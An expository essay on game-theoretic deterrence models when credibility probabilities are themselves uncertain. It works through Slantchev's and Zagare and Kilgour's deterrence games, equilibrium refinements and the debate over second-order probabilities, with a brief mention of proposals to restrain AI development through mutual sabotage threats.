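# Deterrence equilibria when the probabilities themselves are uncertain

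## What a deterrence game takes as known

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by leading it to expect that acting would leave it worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, includes models of deterrence in which neither side knows whether the other would fight. These models assume that each side knows the probability that the other would. Governments rarely know such probabilities, and it is not obvious how much of the theory holds without them.

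Suppose a state is considering whether to threaten a neighbour. It values the outcome at 10 if the neighbour gives way, −1 if the neighbour resists and they fight, and 0 if it makes no threat. If the chance of resistance is R, a threat is worth 10(1 − R) − R, or 10 − 11R, which is positive only when R is below 10/11 (roughly 0.91). The state's intelligence service estimates R at "about 0.9". That could mean 0.90, where a threat is worth 0.1 and the state should make it, or 0.92, where a threat is worth −0.12 and the state should not. The payoffs come from Slantchev (2017), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of course notes on escalation. The 0.91 cut-off is an original calculation from his numbers, as are the worked figures below that are not attributed to him.

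Near the cut-off, the two choices are worth almost the same to the state making the threat, so a small error in its probability does it little harm. The same error may do great harm to a neighbour that was counting on peace. On one side of the cut-off nothing happens, and on the other the neighbour must either give way and lose 10 or risk a war in which it would lose 15.

The same difficulty applies to proposals to restrain frontier AI development through mutual threats of sabotage, especially Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (2025). These proposals rest on the prediction that states will hold back because each expects its rivals to strike otherwise, but there is little history from which to estimate how likely such a strike would be.

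### Payoffs, threats and credibility

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the moves open to each, what each knows when it moves, and each player's payoff for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the player likes that outcome. In the deterrence game, a Challenger may upset the status quo, and a Defender must then resist or give in. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Uncertainty and mutual deterrence*, distinguish this situation, where only one side is content with the status quo, from mutual deterrence, where each side feels threatened by the other.

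In Slantchev's version, the Challenger moves first and either threatens or does nothing. The Defender answers a threat by resisting or giving in. If the Defender resists, the Challenger must fight or back down, and the threat is credible only if the Challenger would fight. Game theorists call a player who prefers conflict to backing down a hard type, and one with the reverse preference a soft type. The Challenger loses 10 by backing down, so a Challenger that would lose only 1 by fighting is a hard type, and one that would lose 12 is a soft type.

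If both players know each other's types, a soft Defender would resist a soft Challenger, so the Challenger never threatens. The same Defender would give in to a hard Challenger, since a payoff of −10 is better than −15, so the Challenger threatens. As Slantchev points out, war happens in neither case. Zagare and Kilgour state the general rule that perfect deterrence requires perfect credibility when players know everything and cannot sign binding agreements. Once types are private, credibility becomes a matter of degree. A player's credibility is then the probability that its rival assigns to its being hard, written p for the Defender and q for the Challenger.

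The chance of resistance, R, can exceed p because a soft Defender may also resist, hoping that the Challenger is bluffing. If it does so with probability s, then R = p + (1 − p)s. An R of 0.9 could mean that p is 0.9 and soft Defenders always give in, or that p is 0.8 and soft Defenders resist half the time. The modeller assumes a value for p and finds s by solving the game.

### What the Defender learns from a threat

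A threat is evidence about whether the Challenger is hard or soft. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much the Defender should change its estimate. In Slantchev's example, the Defender's prior, or starting probability that the Challenger is hard, is q = 1/2. Suppose hard Challengers always threaten and soft ones bluff one time in three (b = 1/3). Out of 600 Challengers, all 300 hard ones would threaten, and so would 100 of the 300 soft ones. Of the 400 who threaten, 300 are hard, so the Defender's revised probability x after a threat is 3/4. In symbols, x = q / (q + (1 − q)b).

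Let x be the probability that the Challenger is hard. For a soft Defender, resisting yields 10 if the Challenger is soft and −15 if it is hard, which averages 10 − 25x, while giving in yields −10. Resisting is better whenever x is below 0.8, so the Defender resists at x = 3/4. But if the Defender always resisted, bluffing would always lose, and soft Challengers would stop doing it. Every threat would then be genuine, the Defender would always give in, and soft Challengers would gain by bluffing again.

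A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a way to resolve this circularity. It is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, given what the player believes, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In Slantchev's game, when the Defender is soft and everyone knows it, soft Challengers bluff one time in four in equilibrium. This brings x to 0.8, which makes the Defender indifferent between resisting and not resisting. The Defender can then resist half the time, which makes the soft Challenger indifferent as well. The game is harder to solve when the Defender's type is also private.

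The definition requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only "wherever the rule applies". If no Challenger ever threatens, applying the rule would mean dividing by zero, so the definition lets the Defender believe anything about a Challenger who unexpectedly does. A peaceful equilibrium can therefore rest solely on the Defender's belief that any threat must be a bluff. Slantchev calls this "threatening with beliefs" and sets such equilibria aside as unreasonable.

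### Harsanyi's lottery

So far we have assumed that the Defender has a prior and that the Challenger knows it. The economist John Harsanyi saw that this assumption skips the hard part. The Challenger's choice depends on what it thinks the Defender's payoffs are, on what it thinks the Defender believes about the Challenger's payoffs, and on further beliefs about beliefs without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the field's slow progress and proposed a way around it.

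The game is modeled as if Nature drew a type for each player by lottery before anyone moved. A type is everything private about a player: its payoffs, its resources and its information about the other side. Each player sees its own type but not its rival's, and both know the odds of the lottery. This turns a game whose rules the players only partly know into one whose rules they know completely but whose first move is partly hidden. Similarly, a poker player cannot see the other hands but knows what is in the deck.

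The odds have to be common knowledge, which means that each side knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Harsanyi says explicitly that if some players did not know the distribution, the new game would not be one of complete information, and the conversion would fail. The probabilities p and q are therefore part of the rules of the game, like the order of moves. In a simple deterrence game, where the two types are drawn independently, the Defender knows exactly what probability the Challenger assigns to the Defender being hard, and the Challenger knows that the Defender knows. Each may be unsure of the other's resolve, but they cannot disagree about p.

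To get from the real situation to the lottery, Harsanyi also had to assume that players use their subjective probabilities exactly as they would use objective ones of the same size. A guess of 0.9 and a measured frequency of 0.9 then lead to the same choice, so the uncertainty in "about 0.9" drops out of the analysis. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, warns that the same mathematics can represent either a real chance move whose result some players have seen or "genuine" incomplete information, where there was no chance move. A crisis between two states looks much more like the second, because no chance move assigned the governments their resolve.

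A modeller can also put uncertainty about a rival's beliefs inside Harsanyi's types. In his own example, two firms compete on price, and the lottery settles each firm's costs and how much it learns about its competitor. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, constructed a "universal" space of types, large enough to hold the whole endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs. However, *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) includes a known example of a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium on that space. The paper proves that equilibria exist for a wide class of games, even when the players start from different priors, provided their beliefs do not differ too much. Roughly, there must be one reference distribution under which the players' types are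 independent, and every player must assign probability zero to any event that has probability zero under it.

Theorists disagree about whether rational players should share a prior. According to Hanson (2006), Robert Aumann held that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, while Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul did not find the argument compelling. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, add that even good reasons for assuming a commonly known model are not reasons for assuming that players have a prior over its states. *Common Knowledge and the Theory of Interaction* points out that it always takes some common knowledge to produce more. The sceptics seem to have the better case when the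 players are hostile governments. A soft state gains by passing for a hard one, so each side has good reason to distrust what the other lets it learn, and it is hard to see how the two would agree on one probability.

### Four uncertainties and what robustness means for each

"Uncertainty" can mean at least four things in this setting. This division is not standard, but it is useful because each kind of uncertainty needs its own test of robustness. A conclusion drawn from an equilibrium is robust if it holds for every possibility that the evidence leaves open, so each test must vary whatever is uncertain.

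The Challenger does not know whether the Defender is hard or soft. Harsanyi designed his lottery to model this kind of uncertainty, and p measures it. A conclusion is robust to uncertainty about type if it holds whichever type Nature has drawn. When R is above 10/11, the conclusion that the Challenger does not threaten is robust, because a Challenger who cannot tell the two types apart threatens neither. The conclusion that resolve protects the Defender from war is not robust when R is lower, because a hard Challenger then threatens and only a hard Defender fights.

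The Challenger's advisers may also be unsure of p itself, and might accept any value between 0.85 and 0.95. If they can say how likely each value is, they have a second-order probability, a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. If they cannot or will not, they face what decision theorists call ambiguity. A prediction is now robust only if it holds at every value in the range. Suppose soft Defenders always give in, so that R equals p. A threat is then worth 0.65 at the bottom of the range and −0.45 at the top. The prediction that a hard Challenger will hold back is therefore not robust, because the range straddles the cut-off. A range from 0.6 to 0.8 is twice as wide but lies entirely below the cut-off, so it supports a robust prediction that a hard Challenger will threaten.

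A player can also be wrong about what its rival believes. Suppose the Defender thinks the Challenger puts p at 0.95, so it expects peace and leaves its army in barracks, but the Challenger in fact puts p at 0.85 and threatens. Both have reasoned correctly from their own numbers, and the mistake is in the Defender's higher-order belief, its belief about the Challenger's belief. Assuming a commonly known prior excludes this mistake. Testing for it means asking what happens when the players are only almost certain that they are in the same game. Dekel and Gul describe two ways of asking, which are to require that whatever the original game rules out stays ruled out in every game close to it, or that whatever the original game predicts remains a prediction in every such game. A government that relies on an equilibrium for its safety needs the first requirement, so that attack stays ruled out,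 because the second ensures only that peace remains one of the possible outcomes.

Lastly, the players may both know a number that the outside analyst does not. Harsanyi excludes this case by imagining an observer who has exactly the information the players share. A real analyst has less information, and can call a conclusion robust if it holds for every value the players might know. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games With Incomplete Information*, set a stricter standard by looking for predictions that hold whatever private information the players may have.

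The chance of deterrence can depend on whether the analyst or the Challenger is uncertain about p. Suppose again that soft Defenders always give in, that both players know p, and that the analyst knows only that it lies between 0.85 and 0.95, with every value equally likely. A hard Challenger holds back whenever p is above the cut-off of 10/11, so the analyst should put the chance of deterrence at about 41 per cent. If the Challenger is instead uncertain over the same range and simply acts on the average, it threatens every time, because the average of 0.90 is below the cut-off.

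## The two-sided deterrence game, solved step by step

The standard form of the deterrence game, which *The assassin and the donor as third players* (Carlson and Dacey, 2009) calls the traditional deterrence game, has four outcomes. If the Challenger makes no threat, the game ends in the status quo (SQ). If the Challenger makes a threat and the Defender gives in, it ends in acquiescence (ACQ). If the Defender resists, the Challenger either escalates, which means war (WAR), or backs down, which is capitulation (CAP).

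Every Challenger likes ACQ best and SQ second, and every Defender likes CAP best and SQ second. Hard and soft types differ only in how they rank their last two outcomes. A hard Challenger prefers WAR to CAP, and a hard Defender prefers WAR to ACQ. Soft players have the reverse preference. All four types therefore prefer the status quo to war.

| Outcome | How the game gets there | Hard Challenger | Soft Challenger | Hard Defender | Soft Defender |
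|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQ | No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACQ | Threat, Defender gives in | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| CAP | Threat, resistance, Challenger backs down | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| WAR | Threat, resistance, Challenger escalates | −1 | −12 | −5 | −15 |

These are Slantchev's payoffs plus a column for the hard Defender, which makes the uncertainty two-sided. The solution below is an original calculation except where a source is cited.

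### Three thresholds

We solve the game by working backwards from the last move. After meeting resistance, a hard Challenger escalates and a soft one backs down, so a soft Challenger's threat is always a bluff.

Now go back to the first move. The Challenger expects resistance with probability R, which is p + (1 − p)s. A hard Challenger gets WAR if the Defender resists and ACQ if it gives in, so a threat is worth making when

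R × WAR + (1 − R) × ACQ > SQ,

which rearranges to

R < (ACQ − SQ) / (ACQ − WAR).

Carlson and Dacey derive the same condition, with P in place of s. The top of the fraction is what the Challenger gains if the threat works, and the bottom is the difference between its payoffs from success and war. With the payoffs in the table, the fraction is 10/11, the cut-off used earlier. For a soft Challenger, CAP replaces WAR because it backs down when it meets resistance, so its threshold is 10/20, or 1/2. The hard Challenger tolerates a much higher risk of resistance because resistance lowers its payoff by only 1, compared with 10 for the soft Challenger.

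One version of the idea that a blackmailer will run risks up to some maximum goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's 1959 "critical risk" model, according to *Unilateral deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000).

The Defender's decision is simpler. A hard Defender always resists, because the worst that can follow is −5 and giving in costs 10. A soft Defender resists when its updated probability that the Challenger is hard is low enough:

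x < (CAP − ACQ) / (CAP − WAR).

With these payoffs the fraction is 0.8, as found earlier. So a soft Defender will resist if the chance of a bluff is greater than one in five, even when it thinks the Challenger is probably hard.

### Who threatens whom

Hard Defenders always resist, so R is at least p. When p is above 10/11, resistance is too likely for either kind of Challenger to threaten, whatever soft Defenders would do, so the status quo survives.

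Suppose next that p is between 1/2 and 10/11. Soft Challengers still stay quiet, because hard Defenders alone are enough to put R above the soft Challengers' threshold. The Defender therefore knows that any threat comes from a hard Challenger, so x is 1 and a soft Defender gives in. R then equals p, which is low enough for hard Challengers to threaten. War breaks out whenever a hard Challenger meets a hard Defender, which happens with probability pq.

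If p is below 1/2, the answer also depends on q. Suppose q is above 0.8. If soft Defenders give in, R equals p, which is low enough for both kinds of Challenger to threaten. Because every Challenger threatens, a threat carries no information. The Defender's belief x therefore stays at q, above 0.8, and a soft Defender is right to give in. The chance of war is again pq, because soft Challengers back down when they meet a hard Defender.

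That reasoning fails when p is below 1/2 and q is below 0.8. If all Challengers threatened, x would equal q and soft Defenders would resist. Soft Challengers therefore bluff just often enough to bring x to 0.8, as they did when everyone knew the Defender was soft. Slantchev derives the bluffing rate, which in this notation is b = q / (4(1 − q)).

Soft Defenders resist just often enough to bring R to 1/2, which makes soft Challengers indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet. Because hard Defenders supply part of that resistance, soft ones resist less than half the time, with probability s = (1/2 − p) / (1 − p), which is 2/7 at p = 0.3. Hard Challengers always threaten, since 1/2 is well below 10/11, and the chance of war is q/2.

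| Defender's credibility p | Challenger's credibility q | Who threatens | What a soft Defender does | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10/11 | Any | Nobody | Has no threat to answer | 0 |
| 1/2 to 10/11 | Any | Hard Challengers | Gives in | pq |
| Below 1/2 | Above 0.8 | All Challengers | Gives in | pq |
| Below 1/2 | Below 0.8 | Hard ones always, soft ones with probability b | Resists with probability s | q/2 |

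When p = 0.3 and q = 1/2, the status quo survives 37.5 per cent of the time. The Defender gives in 31 per cent of the time, war follows 25 per cent of the time, and a bluffer backs down in the remaining 6 per cent. If p is 0.7 instead, bluffing disappears. The status quo then survives half the time, but the chance of war rises to 35 per cent.

### More credibility, more war

That last figure is surprising because credibility is supposed to deter, but the chance of war can rise with p until p is high enough to prevent it. With q fixed at 1/2, the chance of war stays at 25 per cent until p reaches 1/2, then climbs to 35 per cent at p = 0.7 and 45 per cent at p = 0.9, and drops to zero at p = 10/11. With q at 0.9 there is no flat stretch, and the chance of war rises from 27 per cent at p = 0.3 to 81 per cent at p = 0.9 before it too drops to zero. In both cases, war is most likely when p is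 just below the value at which the chance drops to zero.

Becoming more credible never raises the risk of war for either type of Defender. A Defender that is in fact hard fights every hard Challenger that threatens, so its risk of war is q for any p up to 10/11 and zero above that. A Defender that is in fact soft fights only where bluffing occurs. With q = 1/2, its risk falls from 25 per cent at p = 0 to 14 per cent at p = 0.3 and zero at p = 1/2.

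The overall chance of war rises because, in Harsanyi's lottery, p is both the Challenger's belief that the Defender is hard and the actual share of Defenders that are hard. Raising the belief therefore also raises the share of Defenders who will fight. A government that could improve its reputation without changing its actual resolve would only make itself safer. If the belief and the actual share differ, pq is no longer the chance of war.

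Higher credibility can make a hard Defender safer but worse off. At q = 1/2, its expected payoff falls from −1.25 when p is just below 1/2 to −2.5 when p is just above it. This is because a hard Defender earns 10 points for each bluff it calls, and nobody bluffs when p is above 1/2. So a hard Defender that cannot get its credibility past 10/11 would rather look somewhat weak. A soft Defender has the opposite interest, because its expected payoff rises from −6.25 to −5 as p crosses 1/2.

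The chance of war also peaks at an intermediate level of the Challenger's credibility, q. In Slantchev's game, it rises with q to nearly 40 per cent, then falls to zero once q passes 0.8, because a Defender that pessimistic always gives in. Slantchev uses this to reject the common claim that optimism causes wars and pessimism prevents them. The fall is smaller when the game includes hard Defenders. At p = 0.3, the chance of war drops from 40 per cent to 24 per cent as q passes 0.8, then starts rising again.

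### A peace that rests on threats nobody makes

A second equilibrium exists whenever p is below 10/11. In it, no Challenger ever threatens, and soft Defenders would resist if one did. R is therefore 1, and any Challenger would lose by threatening. Resisting makes sense for a soft Defender only if it would put x below 0.8 after a threat. Bayes' rule does not restrict that belief, because threats never occur in this equilibrium. The equilibrium exists even at p = 0.01. At p = 0.9 and q = 1/2, the game therefore has one equilibrium with a 45 per cent chance of war and another with certain peace.

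Slantchev rejects such equilibria because, as he describes them, the Defender would have to regard an unexpected threat as almost certainly a bluff. But with his numbers, the Defender resists whenever x is below 0.8. If q is 1/2, a Defender that treats an unexpected threat as no evidence either way, which is an ordinary way to treat an event it had not thought possible, keeps x at 1/2 and resists.

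Game theorists use tests called refinements to decide which beliefs about unexpected moves are reasonable. The best known is the Intuitive Criterion of Cho and Kreps. As a teaching handout, *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), presents it, an equilibrium fails if some type would gain from an unexpected move once other players correctly identified its type, and no other type could gain from that move whatever other players believed.

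At p = 0.7, the peaceful equilibrium fails the Intuitive Criterion. A soft Challenger cannot gain from a threat, because hard Defenders alone resist 70 per cent of the time, but a hard Challenger's threat would be worth 2.3 if soft Defenders believed it was hard and gave in. At p = 0.3, both types could gain if soft Defenders gave in, the hard one 6.7 and the soft one 4. The criterion therefore cannot rule out either type as the source of a threat, and the peaceful equilibrium passes.

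A stricter test, Banks and Sobel's D1, compares the responses that would make a threat worthwhile for each type. A hard Challenger gains from a threat whenever R is below 10/11, and a soft one only when R is below 1/2. Any response that would tempt the soft type would also tempt the hard type, but not the reverse, so D1 requires the Defender to conclude that the threat came from a hard Challenger. Then x is 1, soft Defenders give in, R falls to p, and hard Challengers start threatening. The peaceful equilibrium therefore fails D1 for every p below 10/11. *The Intuitive and Divinity Criterion* (Munoz-Garcia and Espinola-Arredondo, 2011) presents economic examples in which D1 narrows down the equilibria and the Intuitive Criterion does not. The same is true of the deterrence game when p is below 1/2.

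The "Stiglitz critique", described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on signalling, raises doubt about how much weight D1 should carry. Cho and Kreps motivated their test by imagining a speech in which the player who makes the unexpected move explains how others should read it. According to the critique, if players can make such speeches, the game should include the speeches and what listeners infer from them.

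D1 shows one way the peace could break down, but it relies on a belief that would become false once players acted on it. Suppose p = 0.3 and Defenders accept the argument behind D1, so they believe that every Challenger who threatens is hard. Soft Defenders then give in, and a soft Challenger can expect a payoff of 4 from threatening. Soft Challengers would therefore start threatening, making the Defenders' belief false.

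The same slides mention another approach, which is to assume enough noise that no observation is impossible. Suppose both types of Challenger very occasionally issue a threat by accident, at the same rate. Bayes' rule then applies to every threat and leaves x equal to q. The peaceful equilibrium survives if q is below 0.8, because soft Defenders resist and Challengers don't gain from deliberate threats, but it collapses if q is above 0.8. Under this approach, peace depends on how likely the Challenger seemed to be hard before the threat, which D1 ignores.

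The case for rejecting the peaceful equilibrium also depends on what makes a Challenger hard. In the running example, both types lose 10 by backing down, and they differ in how badly war would hurt them. If instead both types lost 5 in a war, but the soft type lost 2 by backing down and the hard type lost 10, the hard type's threshold would be 10/15, or about 0.67, and the soft type's would be 10/12, or about 0.83. The soft type would then be more willing to threaten, because it would lose only 2 by backing down. Under D1, the Defender would have to attribute an unexpected threat to a soft Challenger, so it would resist, and the peaceful equilibrium would survive at every value of p.

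Carlson and Dacey's conclusion fits this second kind of Challenger. They add a third player, the Assassin, who stands for domestic opponents who may attack a leader for backing down. They find that Challengers who would back down are more prone to start a crisis than those who would escalate, and they call this "remarkably counterintuitive". However, they assign both types the same value for war. Where Challengers agree about how bad backing down would be but differ about war, as in the running example, the hard ones, who would escalate, are more prone to start a crisis. Preference orders alone are not enough to tell which kind a real Challenger is. A leader who fears humiliation and a leader who expects to lose little in a war both count as hard, but they have different implications for whether this peace is reasonable.

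### Perfect deterrence theory

*Asymmetric Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 1993) solves a game with the same sequence of moves and uncertainty on both sides. Zagare and Kilgour later made the game part of a general account, perfect deterrence theory, in their book *Perfect Deterrence* (2000).

Zagare and Kilgour were reacting against the classical theory of nuclear deterrence. According to Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, one branch of that theory modelled nuclear rivalry as the game of Chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both sides. No rational state would then carry out its threat, and a rational rival would know that and attack. To explain why the superpowers did not go to war during the Cold War, classical theorists had to treat each state as rational when it was being deterred and irrational when it was deterring its rival. Zagare and Kilgour instead require players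 to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never reach, and let preferences vary, so that some players would rather fight than give in.

Kim (2020), in *Implications of Perfect Deterrence Theory for South Korea*, tabulates their five equilibria for the one-sided game, with North Korea as Challenger and South Korea as Defender. The conditions use three thresholds built from the players' payoffs, which equal 10/11, 1/2 and 0.8 in the running example. The equilibria correspond to the regions above. Certain Deterrence occurs when p is above 10/11. In the Separating Equilibrium, only hard Challengers threaten. The Bluff and Attack Equilibria both require p below 1/2, with q below 0.8 for Bluff and above 0.8 for Attack. The fifth, Steadfast Deterrence, is the peaceful equilibrium that exists whenever p is below 10/11.

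So Slantchev and the theory's founders agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether to keep Steadfast Deterrence. Slantchev drops equilibria of this kind. Zagare and Kilgour keep it as a rational possibility, though Kim, following them, ranks it as less robust than Certain Deterrence because another equilibrium always exists under the same conditions. If Steadfast Deterrence is kept, both peace and a breakdown of deterrence are possible at every p below 10/11. Zagare accepts this and concludes that deterrence is fragile, because the theory's games always have an equilibrium in which nobody contests the status quo, but it is hardly ever the only one. Kim admits that the theory loses some predictive power as a result, since after the event one can only guess which equilibrium the two sides were playing.

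Some of the theory's other claims hold whichever equilibrium is played. One is that a threat cannot deter, however credible it is, unless it is also capable. In Zagare and Kilgour's sense, a Defender's threat is capable if the Challenger prefers the status quo to war. Suppose a hard Challenger would gain 1 from a war. Its threshold is then 10/9, which is more than 1, so it will threaten even if resistance is certain. Capability is not sufficient for deterrence either, since every Challenger in the running example prefers the status quo to war and war still happens.

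Zagare also denies that making war worse always strengthens deterrence, and the example shows why. Start at p = 0.92 and q = 1/2, where nobody threatens, and make war worse by 6 for every type on both sides. A hard Challenger would now lose 7 in a war, and would still fight rather than back down and lose 10. But a hard Defender would now lose 11 by fighting and only 10 by giving in, so there are no hard Defenders left. Leaving Steadfast Deterrence aside, in the solution of the new game hard Challengers always threaten and Defenders resist half the time, and the chance of war rises from zero to 25 per cent. For the same reason, Zagare favours a minimum deterrent, destructive enough to hurt the rival but not so destructive that nobody believes the Defender would use it.

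The hard Challenger's threshold also depends on how much it likes the status quo, a factor Zagare thinks classical theorists neglected. Adding 2 to the value of the status quo lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.73, while making war worse by 2 lowers it only to 0.77. Improving the status quo always lowers the threshold more than making war worse by the same amount, as long as the Challenger prefers the status quo to war. Kim nevertheless urges South Korea to concentrate on making war worse for the North, and says the mathematics supports this advice, though the formula supports the opposite. Kim's political reasons are better: a dictator's satisfaction with the status quo can change suddenly, and money meant to improve it may pay for missiles.

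Kim also tries to match the equilibria to events. In August 2015 North Korea shelled a South Korean loudspeaker, the South fired back, and the North threatened military action within 48 hours and then did nothing. Kim reads this as the Bluff Equilibrium, which is plausible because a Challenger that backs down must have been soft, and soft Challengers threaten only when p is low. But soft Challengers also threaten in the Attack Equilibrium, where they sometimes face a Defender that resists. The incident is therefore some evidence that p is low, but little evidence about q.

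Statistical tests can provide better evidence than single cases because they can compare how often each outcome occurs. In the main direct test, published in 2011, the political scientist Stephen Quackenbush compared the theory's predicted outcomes with the historical record and found the predictions "generally supported". Zagare regards this as the most persuasive evidence for the theory, though as one of its founders he has an interest in its success. He acknowledges that Quackenbush first had to construct measures of what each state wanted, which Zagare calls perhaps the most daunting step in testing any theory of this kind.

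A simpler test by Senese and Quackenbush examined 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992. The theory implies that peace should last longer after an imposed settlement, which leaves only one side wanting change, than after a negotiated one, which leaves both sides wanting it. Peace did last longer after imposed settlements, even after they controlled for power shifts and type of government. This supports the theory's claim that one-sided deterrence is more stable than mutual deterrence, but a government can't use the result to determine whether its own p is 0.90 or 0.92.

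## Averaging over an uncertain probability

The solution of the deterrence game predicts what a Challenger will do by comparing the probabilities p and q with fixed thresholds. A Challenger that is unsure of p has no definite value to compare. Carlson and Dacey (2010) raised this problem for the game with uncertainty on both sides in *A Note on Second Order Probabilities in the Traditional Deterrence Game*. In their abstract, they call it a methodological issue that arises naturally in applications, with "potentially interesting implications for the status of the conclusions" that researchers draw. Few others seem to have taken it up. IDEAS, a database of economics papers, lists only two later papers that cite the note, both by Carlson and Dacey.

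The obvious way to represent uncertainty about p is with a second-order probability, a distribution over p's possible values. A Challenger can often ignore almost everything in this distribution. The figures below are original calculations from the running example, except where a source is named.

### Why only the mean seems to matter

Suppose soft Defenders always give in, so that R equals p. A hard Challenger thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that p is 0.85, a 50 per cent chance that it is 0.90 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.95. A threat is worth 0.65, 0.10 or −0.45 in these cases, which averages 0.155 when weighted by these chances. The Challenger gets the same result by putting the mean of p, 0.895, into the formula 10 − 11p.

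The two answers agree because the value of a threat is a straight-line function of p, and the average of a straight-line function is its value at the average. The function is still a straight line when soft Defenders sometimes resist, as long as s is fixed. An expected-utility player, which ranks its options by their average payoff, therefore needs only the mean of p, however wide the spread. A Challenger values a threat at 0.1 whether it knows that p is exactly 0.9 or thinks p has a 90 per cent chance of being 1 and a 10 per cent chance of being 0.

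Decision theorists call this the reduction of compound probabilities. A lottery whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries is worth the same as a single lottery with the odds multiplied out. D'Agostini (2016), in *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)*, demonstrates this with six boxes of five balls each. The boxes contain 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 white balls. He picks a box at random without revealing which, and the chance of drawing a white ball from it is 1/2, because the draw is equivalent to one from all 30 balls, 15 of them white. An open box with equal numbers of black and white balls also gives 1/2, so he sees no reason to prefer either box for a single draw. Many people in his audiences do prefer the open box, whichever colour wins, and theories that allow for this preference have to give up the straight-line assumption.

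Kyburg (2013) gives the general argument in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a 1987 conference paper. Suppose a person has several candidate probability distributions over the states of the world, and a second-order probability for each. The person's actual probability for any state must be the average of the probabilities the candidates assign to it, weighted by their second-order probabilities, or a cunning bettor could exploit the difference. The expected payoff of an action is then a sum over candidates and states together, the same as if it were calculated from a single joint distribution. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute conceptually" to the analysis of uncertainty.

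### Does a probability of a probability make sense?

Some critics went further and doubted that second-order probabilities mean anything. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), which Carlson and Dacey cite, the philosopher Frank Ramsey measured belief by the bets a person would accept. A Challenger that decides once whether to threaten is in effect making one bet, and its choice depends on one number. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, which also dates from the 1980s, notes that nobody could tell from a bet on a single event whether the bettor had a two-level distribution in mind or the equivalent single probability. The outcome doesn't show whether p "really was" 0.85 or 0.95 either, because once the Defender's type is known, the probability that it is hard is simply 1 or 0.

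Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, rejected the idea of an unknown true probability. According to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify, and denied that a person's probabilities are guesses about objective ones. His substitute, as Schwarz (2025) describes it in *De Finetti's Gambit*, derives talk of chance from symmetries in belief. Someone who thinks the order of heads and tails in an endless series of tosses is irrelevant will bet exactly as if the coin had an unknown bias and they had a probability distribution over it. Schwarz says that the approach is popular in some parts of statistics and philosophy but not widely accepted. It helps little with deterrence, because it needs a long series of crises that the Challenger regards as interchangeable.

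Leonard Savage, another founder of the subjective theory, admitted that he felt surer of some probabilities than of others. Kyburg reports that Savage thought this feeling was useful only when a person's probabilities contradict one another, in which case the person should give up the ones they feel less sure of.

Averaging over p also risks an infinite regress. If the Challenger is unsure of p, it is probably unsure of its distribution over p too, and would need a third-order probability for that. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) presents this as a dilemma. If the regress stops at a definite distribution, it is puzzling why the Challenger should be certain of that distribution when it could not be certain of p. If it never reaches one, the Challenger is left with a range of expected payoffs, as it would be without second-order probabilities. Near a threshold, a small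 change in the distribution can change the decision. Extending the earlier range of 0.85 to 0.95 up to 0.97, with all values still equally likely, raises the mean from 0.90 to 0.91, and the Challenger should then hold back instead of threatening. It is hard to believe that a government that does not know p could know where the range ends.

Defenders of second-order probabilities reply that these probabilities capture how easily a person would change their mind. Kyburg gives two examples. A coin's chance of heads is "almost certainly" a half. The chance that a woman in a blue suit will choose a blue tie seems to be 0.8, but he may be no more than 50 per cent confident of that number. He says the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Hugh Mellor hold that such differences in confidence are psychologically real and that first-order probabilities miss them. He also grants that Zoltan Domotor and Chaim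 Gaifman built formal systems in which second-order probabilities are distinct from first-order ones, so the notion is at least coherent.

Pearl's answer, which develops a suggestion of de Finetti's, seems the most convincing. He holds that being unsure of a probability means knowing of other facts that might well be true and would change the estimate considerably if they were. He imagines a coin from a dishonest gambler's basement, with an 80 per cent chance of being fair, a 10 per cent chance of being biased to land heads 60 per cent of the time and a 10 per cent chance of being biased to land heads 40 per cent of the time. The estimate for heads is 1/2, as for an ordinary coin, but learning how the gambler made the coin could change that estimate. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) takes the same approach, treating higher-order probabilities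 as conditional expectations within an ordinary probability model.

In the deterrence game, p might be 0.97 if the Defender's army backs its government and 0.85 if it does not. Someone could check whether the army backs the government, so even de Finetti could assign that a probability. Treating uncertainty about p as uncertainty about such facts answers the objection that second-order probabilities are meaningless. But it does not make the Challenger any surer of the probabilities it assigns to those facts, so the dilemma about where to stop remains.

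### When p and s vary together

Kyburg's argument implies that second-order probabilities, even if they make sense, should not change any single decision. But his argument is easy to misapply, because the Challenger may be unsure of s as well as p. In the solved game, the Challenger can work out s from the payoffs. A real Challenger may not know how the situation looks to soft Defenders, and so may not know how often they would resist.

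Multiplying out the formula for the total chance of resistance gives R = p + s − ps. The average of the product ps is the product of the averages only if p and s are uncorrelated. In general,

mean of R = (R computed from the mean of p and the mean of s) − covariance of p and s.

The covariance of p and s is the mean of ps minus the product of their means. It is positive if p and s tend to rise and fall together.

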